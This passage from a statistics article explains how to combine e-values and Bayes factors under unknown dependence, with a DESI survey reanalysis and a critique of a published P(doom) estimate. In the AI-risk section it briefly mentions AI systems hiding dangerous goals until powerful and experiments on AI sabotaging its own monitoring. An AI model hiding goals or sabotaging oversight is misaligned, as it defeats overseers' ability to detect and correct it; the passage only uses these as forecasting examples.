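| 10 | 5.3 rounds | 1.9 rounds |

Their theory explains why averaging gives up strength when several groups respond. If each informative stream of data gains strength at a rate of $D$ per round, $\ell$ independent such streams can together gain $\ell D$ per round, but in the long run the average gains only $D$, however many streams are informative.

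They also prove that the average has the highest guaranteed expected strength when the streams are independent and alike, and at least one is informative but nobody knows which. The worst case is that only one stream is informative, and in that case the average is the best possible e-variable. Someone who expects several streams to be informative can do better, but will get a weaker result if only one is.

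## What can partial knowledge of the overlap recover?

Averaging loses so much strength because it has to remain valid under every possible dependence, including exact copying. Someone who can rule out some of those dependences can use a stronger rule. Each stronger rule can fail if its assumption is false, but some fail much less badly than others.

### Averaging within groups and multiplying across them

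Suppose the evidence falls into groups. Items in the same group may overlap in unknown ways, but the groups are independent of each other under the null. The average of each group is then a valid e-value, and so is the product of the averages:

$$\prod_{g=1}^{G}\Big(\frac{1}{|S_g|}\sum_{k\in S_g}E_k\Big),$$

where $S_g$ is the set of items in group $g$.

For example, suppose three articles about one experiment have factors of 4, 6 and 5, a survey has a factor of 3, and two analyses of one historical record have factors of 2 each. The group averages are 5, 3 and 2, and multiplying them gives a combined factor of 30. Multiplying all six factors instead gives 1,440, and averaging all six gives 3.7. If these three results are used as Bayes factors with a prior probability of 10%, the posterior probabilities are 77%, 99.4% and 29%, respectively.

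Vovk and Wang show that the rule also works for consecutive blocks of sequential e-values. More generally, it works whenever every e-value in a later group has a mean of at most 1 given the results of the earlier groups.

Grouping fails when dependence between groups goes unnoticed. Suppose the six factors are likelihood ratios for normal measurements, as in the earlier examples with $a=1$, and measurements in different groups have a correlation of 0.1. The grouped result then has a mean of $e^{0.3}\approx1.35$ under the null, so it overstates the evidence slightly. If the factors within each group are also identical, the grouped mean is still 1.35, but the product of all six has a mean of about 164.

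If a link between two groups seems likely, merging them is the safe choice. Merging the survey with the historical record gives $5\times(3+2+2)/3\approx11.7$. The grouping must be based on what is known about the sources, because trying several groupings and reporting the largest result invalidates the guarantee.

Some overlaps do not divide into groups. A forecast for Monday to Wednesday shares two days with one for Tuesday to Thursday, which shares two days with the next, so a chain of overlaps connects all the forecasts. But forecasts that start three days apart have no days in common. *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (2026) handles this pattern by multiplying the e-values whose starting times are $h$ steps apart, where $h$ is the number of time steps each block of data covers, and then averaging the $h$ resulting products with equal weights. The average loses at most $\log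 h$ in strength compared with the largest product.

The same paper uses a similar method for experimental units that may affect each other. It multiplies the e-values within each set of unlinked units, then averages the products. If the links are unknown, each set contains only one unit, so the method averages the e-values of individual units.

### Averages of products

If all the e-values are independent or sequential, the full product is valid, but one worthless input can ruin it. A more robust choice is to fix a number $n$ in advance, multiply the e-values in every possible set of $n$, and average the products:

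$$U_n=\frac{1}{\binom{K}{n}}\sum_{|S|=n}\ \prod_{k\in S}E_k.$$

The U-statistic $U_n$ is the average of the products of all sets of $n$ e-values chosen from the $K$ available. $U_1$ is the plain average and $U_K$ is the full product. When the e-values are independent or sequential, each product is a valid e-value, so their average is too. Vovk and Wang prove that these rules and their weighted averages are also admissible in both settings.

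The table shows what happens as inputs become worthless. The last column gives the result of staking half of the current capital on each e-value, which means multiplying the numbers $(1+E_k)/2$.

| Factors | $U_1$ | $U_2$ | $U_3$ | $U_4$ | $U_5$ | Half stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 3, 2, 0.5 | 4.1 | 14.1 | 40.6 | 94 | 150 | 37.1 |
| 10, 5, 3, 2, 0 | 4 | 13.1 | 34 | 60 | 0 | 24.8 |
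| 10, 5, 3, 0, 0 | 3.6 | 9.5 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 8.3 |

A single zero makes the product zero, while $U_3$ falls only from 40.6 to 34. Someone who expects about three of the five sources to be informative might therefore choose $n \le 3$. The half-stakes rule requires no choice of $n$, because it is a weighted average of the constant 1 and all five U-statistics.

Positive dependence makes U-statistics invalid, but less severely when $n$ is small. For the equally correlated normal measurements in the earlier example, $U_n$ has the same mean under the null as a product of $n$ factors, however many measurements there are. With ten measurements, $a=1$ and a correlation of 0.3, that mean is 1.35 for $U_2$ and about 730,000 for the product of all ten factors.

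Even a small excess over 1 in the expected product matters if data keep arriving. Dubey and Huo show that if the factors from each round have an expected product of $\rho$, and the rounds are independent, the running product has a mean of $\rho^t$ after $t$ rounds. With $\rho = 1.05$, the mean is about 131 after 100 rounds.

Independent e-values allow some rules that sequential ones do not, because the analyst can look at them in any order. One of Vovk and Wang's examples picks one of two e-values at random and stakes everything on it. If it turns out to be $e$, the rule stakes a fraction $e/(1+e)$ of the resulting capital on the other. Averaging over the two orders gives

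$$\frac12\Big(\frac{e_1}{1+e_1}+\frac{e_2}{1+e_2}\Big)(1+e_1e_2).$$

The formula is valid for independent e-values, but it can fail for sequential ones. Suppose the first e-value is 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the second laboratory chooses its bet after seeing it. If the first e-value is 0, the second laboratory does not bet, so its e-value is 1. If the first is 2, the second is 9 with probability 1/9 and 0 otherwise. The formula then has a mean of 1.10, above the limit of 1 for an e-value.

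### A known bound on the expected product

A numerical limit on the overlap can replace independence. Wang observes that if two e-variables satisfy $\mathbb{E}[E_1E_2]\le s$ under the null, then

$$\frac{e_1e_2}{s}$$

is a valid e-value, because dividing by $s$ brings the mean down to at most 1. In the normal example with $a=1$, a correlation of at most 0.3 gives $s=e^{0.3}\approx1.35$. Two factors of 5 then combine to 25/1.35 = 18.5. Dividing by the bound costs 0.3 in strength, while averaging the two factors costs $\log5\approx1.6$.

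With more than two e-values, one can average $e_ie_j/s_{ij}$ over all the pairs. The same reasoning applies to larger products when their means have known bounds. For the factors 10, 5, 3, 2 and 0.5, with every correlation equal to 0.3, the results are:

| $n$ | $U_n$ | Mean of $U_n$ under the null | $U_n$ divided by its mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 1 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 14.1 | 1.35 | 10.4 |
| 3 | 40.6 | 2.46 | 16.5 |
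| 4 | 94 | 6.05 | 15.5 |
| 5 | 150 | 20.1 | 7.5 |

Every number in the last column is a valid e-value if the analyst chose that $n$ in advance. None is the joint Bayes factor, which is about 9.8 if the correlation is the same under both hypotheses. Someone who knew that much about the measurements should use 9.8 to update a prior.

If the bound is slightly wrong, the resulting error is small. For a true correlation of 0.4, the product of two factors divided by $e^{0.3}$ has a mean of $e^{0.1}\approx1.11$. But the bound has to apply to the e-values, not just to the measurements behind them. Likelihood ratios for a mean of 2 instead of 1 have an expected product of $e^{4r}$, so a correlation of 0.3 requires dividing by 3.3.

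Knowing each e-value's individual distribution can help even when the overlap is unknown. In the example with $a=1$, each e-value has a mean square of $e\approx2.72$ under the null. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expected product of two of them is therefore at most 2.72, whatever their dependence. Dividing the product by 2.72 gives a valid e-value, so two e-values of 5 combine to at least $25/2.72\approx9.2$, even if one is a copy of the other.

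This exceeds the largest input, which no rule can do for arbitrary e-values. It is possible here because the rule uses each e-value's known distribution under the null. Wang treats known distributions as a separate case, in which one may transform each e-value before averaging as long as the transformed value's mean under the null is at most 1.

### When one success makes another less likely

The earlier covariance formula shows that the plain product of two e-values is valid if their correlation under the null is zero or negative. For example, an urn holds two red and two blue balls under the null, and someone draws two without replacement. Each draw scores 1.5 for red and 0.5 for blue. A red ball on the first draw makes red less likely on the second, so the scores are negatively correlated, and their product has a mean of about 0.92.

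For a longer list of e-values, nonpositive pairwise correlations justify using $U_2$ but not products of three or more. Let two independent e-values each be 0 or 2 with equal probability, and let a third be 2 when they match and 0 when they differ. Every pair is independent, but all three equal 2 with probability 1/4. Their product is 8 in that case and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 2, above the limit of 1 for an e-value.

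*Multiple testing under negative dependence* (2022) gives a condition that rules out such cases:

$$P(E_1>x_1,\dots,E_K>x_K)\le\prod_{k=1}^K P(E_k>x_k)\quad\text{for all thresholds } x_1,\dots,x_K.$$

This condition means that the e-values are all large together no more often than if they were independent. The full product and all the U-statistics are then valid. The condition is probably rare among arguments for the same claim, since shared sources and assumptions usually make their errors positively correlated.

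### Identical and exchangeable e-values

Knowing that all the e-values are copies of each other gives no improvement over averaging them. Wang shows that the largest e-value is then a valid result, but the e-values are all equal, so the largest equals the average.

E-values are exchangeable if reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Repeated random splits of one dataset produce exchangeable e-values. For such e-values, the probability under the null that any running average (the first e-value, the average of the first two, and so on) reaches a threshold $\beta>1$ is at most $1/\beta$. A rule that returns $\beta$ if some running average reaches it, and 0 otherwise, is therefore valid.

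With $\beta=5$, this rule returns 5 for the factors 10, 5, 3, 2 and 0.5 in that order, while their average is 4.1. In the reverse order it returns 0, because no running average reaches 5. The analyst has to fix the threshold and the order without looking at the values. Wang notes that neither this rule nor a weighted average dominates the other, and leaves open whether the rule is admissible.

### Choosing among the averages in hindsight

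With a U-statistic, the analyst has to fix $n$ before seeing the data. Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026), in *Combining e-values using demi-supermartingales*, prove that one can choose it afterwards if the e-values are independent and a p-value is all one needs. If $M$ is the largest of $1,U_1,\dots,U_K$, then

$$P(M\ge c)\le\frac1c\quad\text{for every } c>0,$$

so $1/M$ is a p-value. They call this method SymPol, short for symmetric polynomials. For the three rows of factors in the first table, $M$ is 150, 60 and 15, and the p-values are 0.007, 0.017 and 0.067.

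The result also covers a gambler who looks back over all the e-values and picks the single fraction that would have been best to stake on each one. Wang and Zhao conjectured in 2003 that this hindsight requires no penalty, and Gaffke proposed a more general version in 2005. Earlier theorems included a penalty that, for 99 e-values, raised the threshold for a 5% test from 20 to 400. Their one remaining advantage is that they hold even if the analyst uses the data to decide when to stop, while SymPol requires a fixed number of e-values.

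The proof treats $1,U_1,U_2,\dots,U_K$ as a sequence, but this sequence is not a supermartingale. For example, suppose two independent e-values are each 0 or 2 with equal probability. If their average $U_1$ is 2, then both are 2 and their product $U_2$ is 4, so the expected next value is higher than the current one.

Ville's inequality holds under a weaker condition than the supermartingale property. Its proof uses only the cases in which the sequence has not yet crossed the threshold, where the values so far are low. It is therefore enough for the sequence to be a demi-supermartingale, which means that its next step has an expected value of at most zero under any weighting that gives lower histories at least as much weight as higher ones. In the example, the step from the average to the product is −1 when the average is 1 (probability 1/2) and +2 when the average is 2 (probability 1/4).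 Weighted by probability, these steps cancel, and giving more weight to the lower average can only make the total negative.

The e-values do not have to be fully independent. It is enough that they are "co-valid", meaning that each has a mean of at most 1 given *all* the others. This holds, for example, if several laboratories share an unknown room temperature and their e-values are independent and valid at every temperature.

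Sequential e-values satisfy the requirement only in one direction, and a counterexample by Ming and colleagues shows that this is not enough. The first e-value is 2 or 0 with equal probability. After a 2, the second laboratory does not bet, so its e-value is 1. After a 0, it makes a bet that pays 8 with probability 1/8 and otherwise nothing. The product is 2 in the first case, and the average is 4 in the second case if the bet wins. So $M$ reaches 2 with probability 1/2 + 1/16 = 9/16, which exceeds the limit of 1/2. A gambler who staked everything on the first bet and lost would have no money for the second, but choosing the average in hindsight ignores that loss.

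$M$ is not an e-value, since it is never below 1 and is sometimes larger. One also cannot multiply the p-value by later evidence without first converting it to an e-value. The standard conversion, $1/(2\sqrt p)$, turns a p-value of 1/150 into an e-value of only 6.1, so most of the gain is lost if the result has to be multiplied by other factors.

When e-values are independent, Gaffke's method can give an even smaller p-value than SymPol. It adds a zero to the list of e-values, averages the list with random weights, and uses the probability that the average is at most 1 as the p-value. Vlassis and Thomas proved in 2026 that this p-value is valid. Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026) show in *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible* that it is never larger than SymPol's. They also found a rule for two e-values that improves on Gaffke's. For e-values of 10 and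 0.5, SymPol gives 0.190, Gaffke's method gives 0.147, and the new rule gives 0.132. When every e-value is at least 1, all three methods give the reciprocal of the product, so the improvements matter only when at least one e-value is below 1. SymPol is still the safer choice under dependence, because its guarantee covers all co-valid e-values.

### The worst case over a family of models

The overlap between the two DESI releases is hard to model from outside the collaboration. In the reanalysis first posted in July 2026, Kim and colleagues explain that for the second release, the DESI collaboration reprocessed the first release's observations, redefined one galaxy sample and changed some of the fitting choices. Measuring how far the first release's errors carry over into the second would require running the same simulated surveys through both analysis pipelines, and outsiders don't have all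 the material for that.

The equally weighted average of 17.51 needs no such information, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fix its weights before the second release was public. A weight of 0.576 or more on the second release would have raised the average above the threshold of 20.

Their weights for future use, 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9, are proportional to each release's observing time. The third release would need an e-value of about 15 to raise the weighted sum from 11.44 to 20. The sum can only grow as releases arrive, so a single 5% limit covers all of them.

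Kim and colleagues also tried to recover more strength by modelling the overlap. Suppose each model $a$ in a family $A$ gives a combined e-value $M(a)$ that is valid if that model is true. Then the smallest of them,

$$M_{\inf}=\inf_{a\in A}M(a),$$

is valid if *any* model in the family is true, because it never exceeds the e-value from the true model. The analyst must not narrow the family after seeing the data.

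In the simplest family, the same fraction of the first release's noise persists in every measurement. The published errors allow any fraction from 0 up to about 0.47. The combined e-value is 1,025 when the fraction is 0, falls to its worst case of 64.7 at 0.31, and grows without limit near the upper end of the range.

Using a single best guess would be much riskier. The lengths of the two observing periods suggest a fraction of 1/3, which gives 66.7. A valid e-value has a mean of at most 1 under the null, but if the true fraction were 0.25, the statistic built for 1/3 would have a mean of 162.

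The worst case falls quickly as the family becomes more flexible:

| Family of models | Worst-case e-value |
|---|---|
| One fraction for all measurements | 64.7 |
| One fraction per distance range | 16.2 |
| One fraction per measured quantity | 1.09 |
| No restriction | 0 |

Capping the correlations instead helps only if the cap is very low. If the correlation between the releases is capped at 0.3 in every direction, the worst case is 2.3, and it stays above 20 only for caps below about 0.18. The simple average is larger than the worst case for every family in the table except the first, which assumes the most.

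Knowing the distribution of a single e-value helped more here than modelling the overlap. In simulations under the null, the chance of an e-value of at least 33.97 was 0.0225%. Doubling that to allow for two releases gives a p-value of 0.00045, which is valid whatever their dependence. The average e-value of 17.51 guarantees only a p-value of at most 0.057. Kim and colleagues still prefer to report e-values, which measure evidence relative to a stated alternative and stay valid across releases under a rule fixed in advance.

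All these figures assume that the published errors and the fixed cosmological background are correct. Removing one of the seven distance ranges lowers the second release's e-value from 33.97 to 0.49. Changing the assumed background instead gives values from 8.7 to 1,417, a wider spread than the difference between averaging the two releases and treating them as independent.

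## Do factors guessed by a forecaster count as e-values?

A factor that a forecaster guesses for an argument is usually not an e-value. The e-values for the DESI releases came from a formula that assigns a value to any data the survey might have produced. A forecaster who says that a piece of news triples the odds of an AI catastrophe has assigned a value to only one outcome. That factor of 3 can be an e-value only if it is part of a rule that also assigns values to the other possible outcomes.

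### What the forecaster would have to state

A forecaster's guessed factors count as e-values only if the forecaster can say what factor each possible observation would have received. The average of these factors, weighted by each observation's probability if no catastrophe is coming, must be at most 1. This must hold for every way the world could avoid a catastrophe.

Suppose the question is whether researchers will find certain warning signs in AI systems this year, and the signs have a 20% chance of appearing if no catastrophe is coming. A forecaster who would multiply the odds by 3 if the signs appear and by 0.5 if they don't passes the test:

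$$0.2\times3+0.8\times0.5=1.$$

These are the likelihood ratios for someone who thinks the signs are 60% likely if a catastrophe is coming. A second forecaster also uses 3 if the signs appear, but leaves the odds alone if they don't:

$$0.2\times3+0.8\times1=1.4.$$

This rule fails for any chance $p>0$ of the signs, because it can raise the odds but never lower them. The sum is $1+2p$, which exceeds 1. Over ten independent questions with $p=0.2$, the expected product is $1.4^{10}\approx29$ even though no catastrophe is coming.

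Ignoring the absence of a sign matters less when the sign was unlikely to appear anyway. A factor of 3 could come from probabilities of 60% and 20%, or of 6% and 2%. In the second case, the absence of the sign should get a factor of 94/98, or about 0.96, and rounding it up to 1 raises the sum only to 1.04.

The null hypothesis of no catastrophe is composite because it covers several possible worlds. For example, the signs might have a 10% chance of appearing if AI is easy to make safe, and a 30% chance if developers only narrowly avert disaster. A factor of 3 when the signs appear and 0.5 when they don't would then average 1.25 in the second case, but an e-value can average at most 1 in each case. To keep the 3, the forecaster would have to lower the 0.5 to 1/7.

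People may find it easier to judge a factor directly than to judge the probabilities behind it. In his 1985 survey *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good made this argument about legal cases, where the separate probabilities are often below $10^{-100}$. He advised people to split the evidence into pieces and check that their judgments are consistent. This check can expose inconsistencies, but it doesn't show that the factors average at most 1.

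According to *Beyond Neyman-Pearson* (2022), the guarantee holds for any e-variable that the analyst chooses before observing the data. A forecaster who fills in the missing factors afterwards can define "warning sign" to fit what happened. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) dismisses claims about how one would have bet as "humbug".

### Arguments that nobody reports

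Even genuine e-values lose their guarantee if someone picks which ones to report. The largest of $N$ e-values never exceeds their sum, so its expected value is at most $N$, but it can come close. Let twelve independent e-variables each be 100 with probability 1% and otherwise 0. The largest of them has a mean of

$$100\times(1-0.99^{12})\approx11.4.$$

Now suppose a forecaster considers twelve arguments and publishes only three, each with a factor of 8. The average of the published factors is 8, which would take a 10% prior to 47%. Counting the nine unreported factors as zero repairs the average:

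$$\frac{8+8+8+9\times0}{12}=\frac{24}{12}=2.$$

This raises the probability to only 18%. The combined factor is valid because it cannot exceed the average of all twelve factors, however the forecaster chose what to publish. If the other nine factors were all 1, the full average would be 2.75, so the forecaster has a reason to disclose them. If the forecaster had considered 24 arguments, counting the 21 unpublished factors as 0 would reduce the average to 1, which provides no evidence.

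The same repair works for any valid merging rule whose output never decreases when an input increases. For example, if the twelve factors were independent, averaging the products of all pairs would give 192/66, or about 2.9.

The forecaster must also decide in advance how many arguments to consider. Suppose two independent e-variables are each 0 or 2 with equal probability. The forecaster looks at the first and reports it if it is 2, but otherwise looks at the second and reports the average of the two. The report is 2 half the time, 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 1.25. For an open-ended search, the forecaster can instead fix an order and weights such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, and report the weighted sum so far.

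Readers have a harder problem because other people have already selected the arguments that reach them. They can't correct the average without knowing how many arguments those people considered and dropped.

Choosing weights after seeing the factors fails for the same reason as selective reporting, as in the earlier lottery example. Choosing the alternative hypothesis afterwards can be worse. Suppose a measurement $X$ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1 under the null, and the analyst sets the alternative's mean equal to whatever reading turns up. The likelihood ratio is then $e^{X^2/2}$, and its expected value under the null is infinite:

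$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{x^2/2}\,\frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dx=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dx=\infty.$$

Kim and colleagues give this reason for not treating a best-fit statistic as an e-value. A forecaster makes the same mistake by reading the news and then choosing the story of AI catastrophe that would have predicted it best.

### Turing's check

Alan Turing found that the expected Bayes factor in favour of a false hypothesis is 1, which makes it possible to test Bayes factors against a track record. Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II*, dates the result to 1940 or 1941, when Good was Turing's main statistical assistant in breaking German naval codes. The result follows from the same cancellation that makes a likelihood ratio an e-variable.

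Good's 1985 survey illustrates the result with a die that may be loaded to land on six one third of the time. A six gives a factor of 2 in favour of loading, and any other number gives 4/5. If the die is actually fair, the expected factor is

$$\tfrac16\times2+\tfrac56\times\tfrac45=1.$$

Good suggested using the theorem to check the calculation of a Bayes factor. In *A Good check on the Bayes factor*, Sekulovski, Marsman and Wagenmakers (2024) turned this suggestion into a procedure for testing software. The user simulates many data sets under one hypothesis, computes the Bayes factor for the other hypothesis on each, and checks whether the average is close to 1. In their coin example, the average settled close to 1 quickly when the coin's bias was random. When the coin was fair and the samples were large, the average had still not settled close to 1 after 100,000 simulations, because rare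 data sets with enormous Bayes factors account for much of the expected value.

Forensic scientists run a similar test on DNA-matching software, using people known not to have contributed to a sample. *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* also describes checking that a factor above $x$ occurs for at most $1/x$ of these people. That limit follows from an average of 1 by Markov's inequality, but testers can check it without observing the rare values that dominate the average. For very large factors, even this check needs a prohibitive number of samples.

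In a more detailed version, a factor of 3 should occur three times as often under the favoured hypothesis as under its rival. In *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*, which the US National Security Agency released in 2011, Good credits this result to Turing as well. *B-B plot* (2026) uses it to check Bayes factors in model selection by comparing their whole distributions under the two hypotheses.

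### Running the check on a forecaster

The same check could work on a forecaster's resolved questions. Each factor is the forecaster's odds of Yes after a piece of news divided by the odds before it. On questions that resolved No, the factors should average about 1, as long as the record includes news that lowered the odds or left them unchanged. On questions that resolved Yes, the reciprocals of the factors should average about 1.

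The table shows what four forecasters would score in the long run if warning signs appear in 60% of cases where the event happens and 20% of cases where it doesn't.

| Factor with signs | Factor without signs | Average on No questions | Average reciprocal on Yes questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 2 | 1.67 |
| 1.73 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The third forecaster hears the same news from two sources and applies the correct factor twice. Each update would pass the check on its own, so detecting the double counting requires checking the total change from the first odds to the last. The fourth forecaster changes the log odds by only half as much as the evidence warrants. These factors are valid e-values, because both averages are below 1, but they are not the correct Bayes factors.

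The average factor over a short record can be misleading. Suppose a forecaster correctly assigns a factor of 50 to something that happens on 1% of No questions, and about 0.5 otherwise. In a record of 50 No questions, there is a 61% chance that the factor of 50 never appears, and the average is then about 0.5. If it appears once, the average is about 1.5.

Okada (2026), in *Optimality of the Half-Order Exponent in the Turing–Good Identities for Bayes Factors*, proposes a more stable comparison. The average square root of the factor when the hypothesis is false should equal the average of one over the square root when it is true. For a true Bayes factor, the values being averaged have a variance of at most 1 in each case, while the variance of the factor itself can be infinite. In the example with the factor of 50, the standard error over 50 questions falls from about 0.70 to 0.09. Okada designed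 the comparison for software, but the algebra also applies to a forecaster with enough questions where the hypothesis is true and enough where it is false.

Human experts may do badly on such tests. Aggadi, Moreton and Busey (2026), in *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*, studied forensic examiners who judged whether two photographs showed the same person. On one common scale, "strong support" stands for a likelihood ratio between 1,000 and 10,000. In one data set of 20 pairs, the study's highest estimate from the pattern of answers was about 27, for a pair that 30 of 57 examiners had rated "strong support". Twenty pairs are too few to measure ratios in the thousands directly, so the exact size of the gap depends on the study's statistical model. Still, these examiners are trained and work on questions with known answers, which forecasters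 of AI catastrophe don't have.

A good record on elections or company earnings is only indirect evidence about a forecaster's factors for AI catastrophe. Questions about human extinction can only add "No" answers to the record, since nobody would be left to record a "Yes". Asking about ten deadlines wouldn't provide ten independent tests, because all ten answers depend on the same course of events.

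### When rival accounts predict the same evidence

A deeper objection is that present evidence may not distinguish between the hypotheses. Suppose one account predicts that AI systems will hide dangerous goals until they are powerful, and another predicts that companies and governments will keep fixing problems as they appear. If both give the same probability to everything seen so far, the Bayes factor between them is 1, and a forecaster's probability stays the same whether it started at 2% or 40%.

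The accounts may also differ on whether the evidence raises or lowers the odds. Suppose a new model finds thousands of security flaws in widely used software. One forecaster takes this as a sign of dangerous capability and doubles the odds of catastrophe. Another expects defenders to benefit more than attackers and halves the odds. If both started at a probability of 10%, they are now at about 18% and 5%.

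On this view, the probability of an AI catastrophe is non-canonical, meaning that reasonable people with different frameworks can look at the same evidence and never converge. But astronomers estimating the probability of an asteroid impact would agree on the physics even without a precedent, and each new observation of the asteroid's path would bring their estimates closer together.

The e-value conditions do not settle the dispute. If the discovery has a 25% chance when no catastrophe is coming, the first forecaster could use a factor of 2 if it happens and 0.67 if it doesn't, and the second could use 0.5 and 1.17. Both rules average 1, so both are valid. People can bet against the same null with different alternatives in mind. If the forecasters also disagree about what a safe world would look like, both can accept a factor only if it averages at most 1 in each version of that world.

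One reply is that a factor of 1 is a legitimate answer. It means that the evidence should not change anyone's odds and that much of a long series of updates may be worthless, but not that probabilities are meaningless.

Another reply is that broad accounts of AI catastrophe contain many narrower claims, about algorithms, economics and politics, that evidence can test separately. Defenders of the objection answer that people can revise each account until it fits the record again. But such a revision should not count as much as a prediction. Suppose an event had a 5% chance under one account and a 50% chance under its rival, both stated beforehand, and it then happened. The factor of 10 against the first account remains after someone revises that account.

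The most practical response is for the two camps to agree on tests in advance. For example, before an experiment on whether AI systems sabotage their own monitoring, they could write down how much each possible result would change their odds. Their factors would then come from a rule fixed before they saw the data, as an e-value requires. This works only if they can find an observation whose meaning they agree on, and it doesn't help them choose the prior.

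### Reporting ignorance instead of a probability

Lohn (2026) proposes expressing this kind of uncertainty without relying on a single probability, in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, the "Belief" in rolling a star is 1/6, because one side certainly has a star. The "Plausibility" is 4/6, because only two sides certainly do not. The gap between them measures ignorance. Someone who had to give a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three sides they had seen has a star.

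For AI risk, Lohn suggests three numbers that add up to 1: certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance. Dividing the first number by the sum of the first two gives a probability. Lohn applies this to a study in which a sceptical group put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. Nobody asked the groups for their three numbers, but the sceptics' could be 0.0005, 0.4995 and 0.5, and the concerned group's could be 0.0005, 0.0015 and 0.998. Both groups would then see equally little evidence for catastrophe but disagree about the evidence against it.

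The result of combining two experts' judgments depends heavily on what their remaining uncertainty means. In Lohn's example, one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. Dempster's rule spreads any conflict between the experts proportionally over the other results, while Yager's rule adds it to ignorance.

| What the experts' remaining 85% and 80% mean | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
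|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |

Both rules assume that the experts are independent, so overlap is a problem here too. Under the first row's reading, ten experts who each repeat the same 15% opinion would produce a Belief of $1-0.85^{10}$, or about 80%. For experts who have read the same articles, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which is based on geometric averages and doesn't treat a repeated opinion as new evidence. But someone still has to decide whether the experts are independent.

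Lohn acknowledges that the combination rules can give paradoxical results, and that Belief may be less accurate than probability because analysts have more practice calibrating probabilities. Lohn's main aim is clearer communication. Policymakers would still ask for a probability, but would also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

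A forecaster can use e-values to answer a similar pair of questions by keeping one set against each hypothesis. With the earlier likelihood ratios of 10 and 0.1, the forecaster would report 5.05 against each hypothesis, while someone with no evidence would report 1 against each. A single product would be 1 in both cases, so it would not distinguish conflicting evidence from no evidence.

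## What do the rules yield for stacks of AI risk updates?

Few published estimates of AI risk show the factors behind them. One that does comes from Liam Robins, then a mathematics student at George Washington University. Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, starts from a 30.63% chance that AI will doom humanity by 2040 and applies three Bayes factors. ("P(doom)" is forecasters' shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) The factors are:

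- 0.75, because past predictions of doom have failed
- 0.2, because superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, put the risk at only 0.12% in a 2023 study
- 0.6, because AI developers and senior officials were acting as though the risk were small

Their product is 0.09, and multiplying the starting probability of 30.63% by 0.09 gives 2.76%. Later that June, after reading an Anthropic paper about misbehaving AI agents, Robins lowered the estimated chance that AI would be aligned by default from 40% to 15%. The starting probability rose to 37.5% and the result to 3.38%.

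This calculation multiplies the probability instead of the odds, which always makes the result too low when the factor is below 1. A probability of 37.5% is odds of 0.6. Multiplying by 0.09 gives odds of 0.054, or a probability of 5.1%.

| Method | Factor on the odds | From 30.63% | From 37.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the probability by all three factors (as published) | – | 2.76% | 3.38% |
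| Multiply the odds by all three factors | 0.09 | 3.8% | 5.1% |
| Use only the superforecasters' factor | 0.2 | 8.1% | 10.7% |
| Average the reciprocals | 0.375 | 14.2% | 18.4% |

The last row uses reciprocals because these factors count against a catastrophe. The reciprocals are 1.33, 5 and 1.67, and their average is 2.67. Dividing the odds by 2.67 lowers the probability from 37.5% to 18.4%. No rule that is valid under arbitrary dependence could lower it below 10.7%, because the combined reciprocal cannot exceed the largest one, 5. The published 3.38% is less than a third of that limit.

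### How the three factors overlap

Superforecasters who estimate the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe probably consider how earlier alarms turned out, and they can see that developers are pressing ahead. Their low estimate may therefore already include much of the other two factors. Developers and officials may also be calm because past alarms came to nothing.

Robins discussed the estimate in July 2025 with Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates. Shapira objected in *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End* that multiplying the factors assumed they were independent, and that a few minutes' thought could produce others that pushed the risk back up. Robins denied having picked the factors to get a low answer. But he also said he felt bound to defer to superforecasters and insiders, describing both as experts, which is a reason to put them in one group. Averaging the reciprocals of their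 factors and multiplying by the remaining 1.33 gives 4.44, which lowers the risk from 37.5% to 11.9%.

The factors also overlap with the starting probability. Robins built that probability from eleven claims that Shapira had listed as possible reasons not to expect doom. Robins gave a 20% chance that people would stop a misaligned AI in time, partly because AI companies have no death wish and would react to a serious threat. The factor of 0.6 is based on nearly the same reasoning, that developers are not suicidal and would stop if they expected to die. Merging rules can't correct this overlap because they only combine the factors with each other.

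Estimates built from a chain of claims also have a dependence problem. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* criticises a five-stage estimate, and points out that even a 90% chance of failure at each stage leaves only a 59% chance that all five fail. Multiplying is exact if each probability assumes that the earlier stages have failed. If the forecaster judges each stage in isolation, and the stages tend to fail together, the product is too low.

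The sizes of the factors are also questionable. A factor of 0.2 implies that superforecasters would be this reassuring in at most 20% of worlds heading for catastrophe, since no probability exceeds 1. That is a bold claim about people who have never had to forecast anything similar. Jeroen Willems, one of Robins's readers, pointed out that the 2023 study had deliberately recruited sceptics, who would probably have given low numbers whether or not catastrophe was coming.

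The factor of 0.75 has a similar problem. Shapira asked what people would see just before a real extinction. They too would see a history without one. If the observation is certain either way, its factor is 1. Robins conceded that 0.75 was not a proper Bayes factor, but raised it only to 0.8. He also raised 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.7. He still multiplied the probability by these factors, which gave a new result of 8%. Multiplying the odds by them instead gives 12%.

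### The 2026 revision

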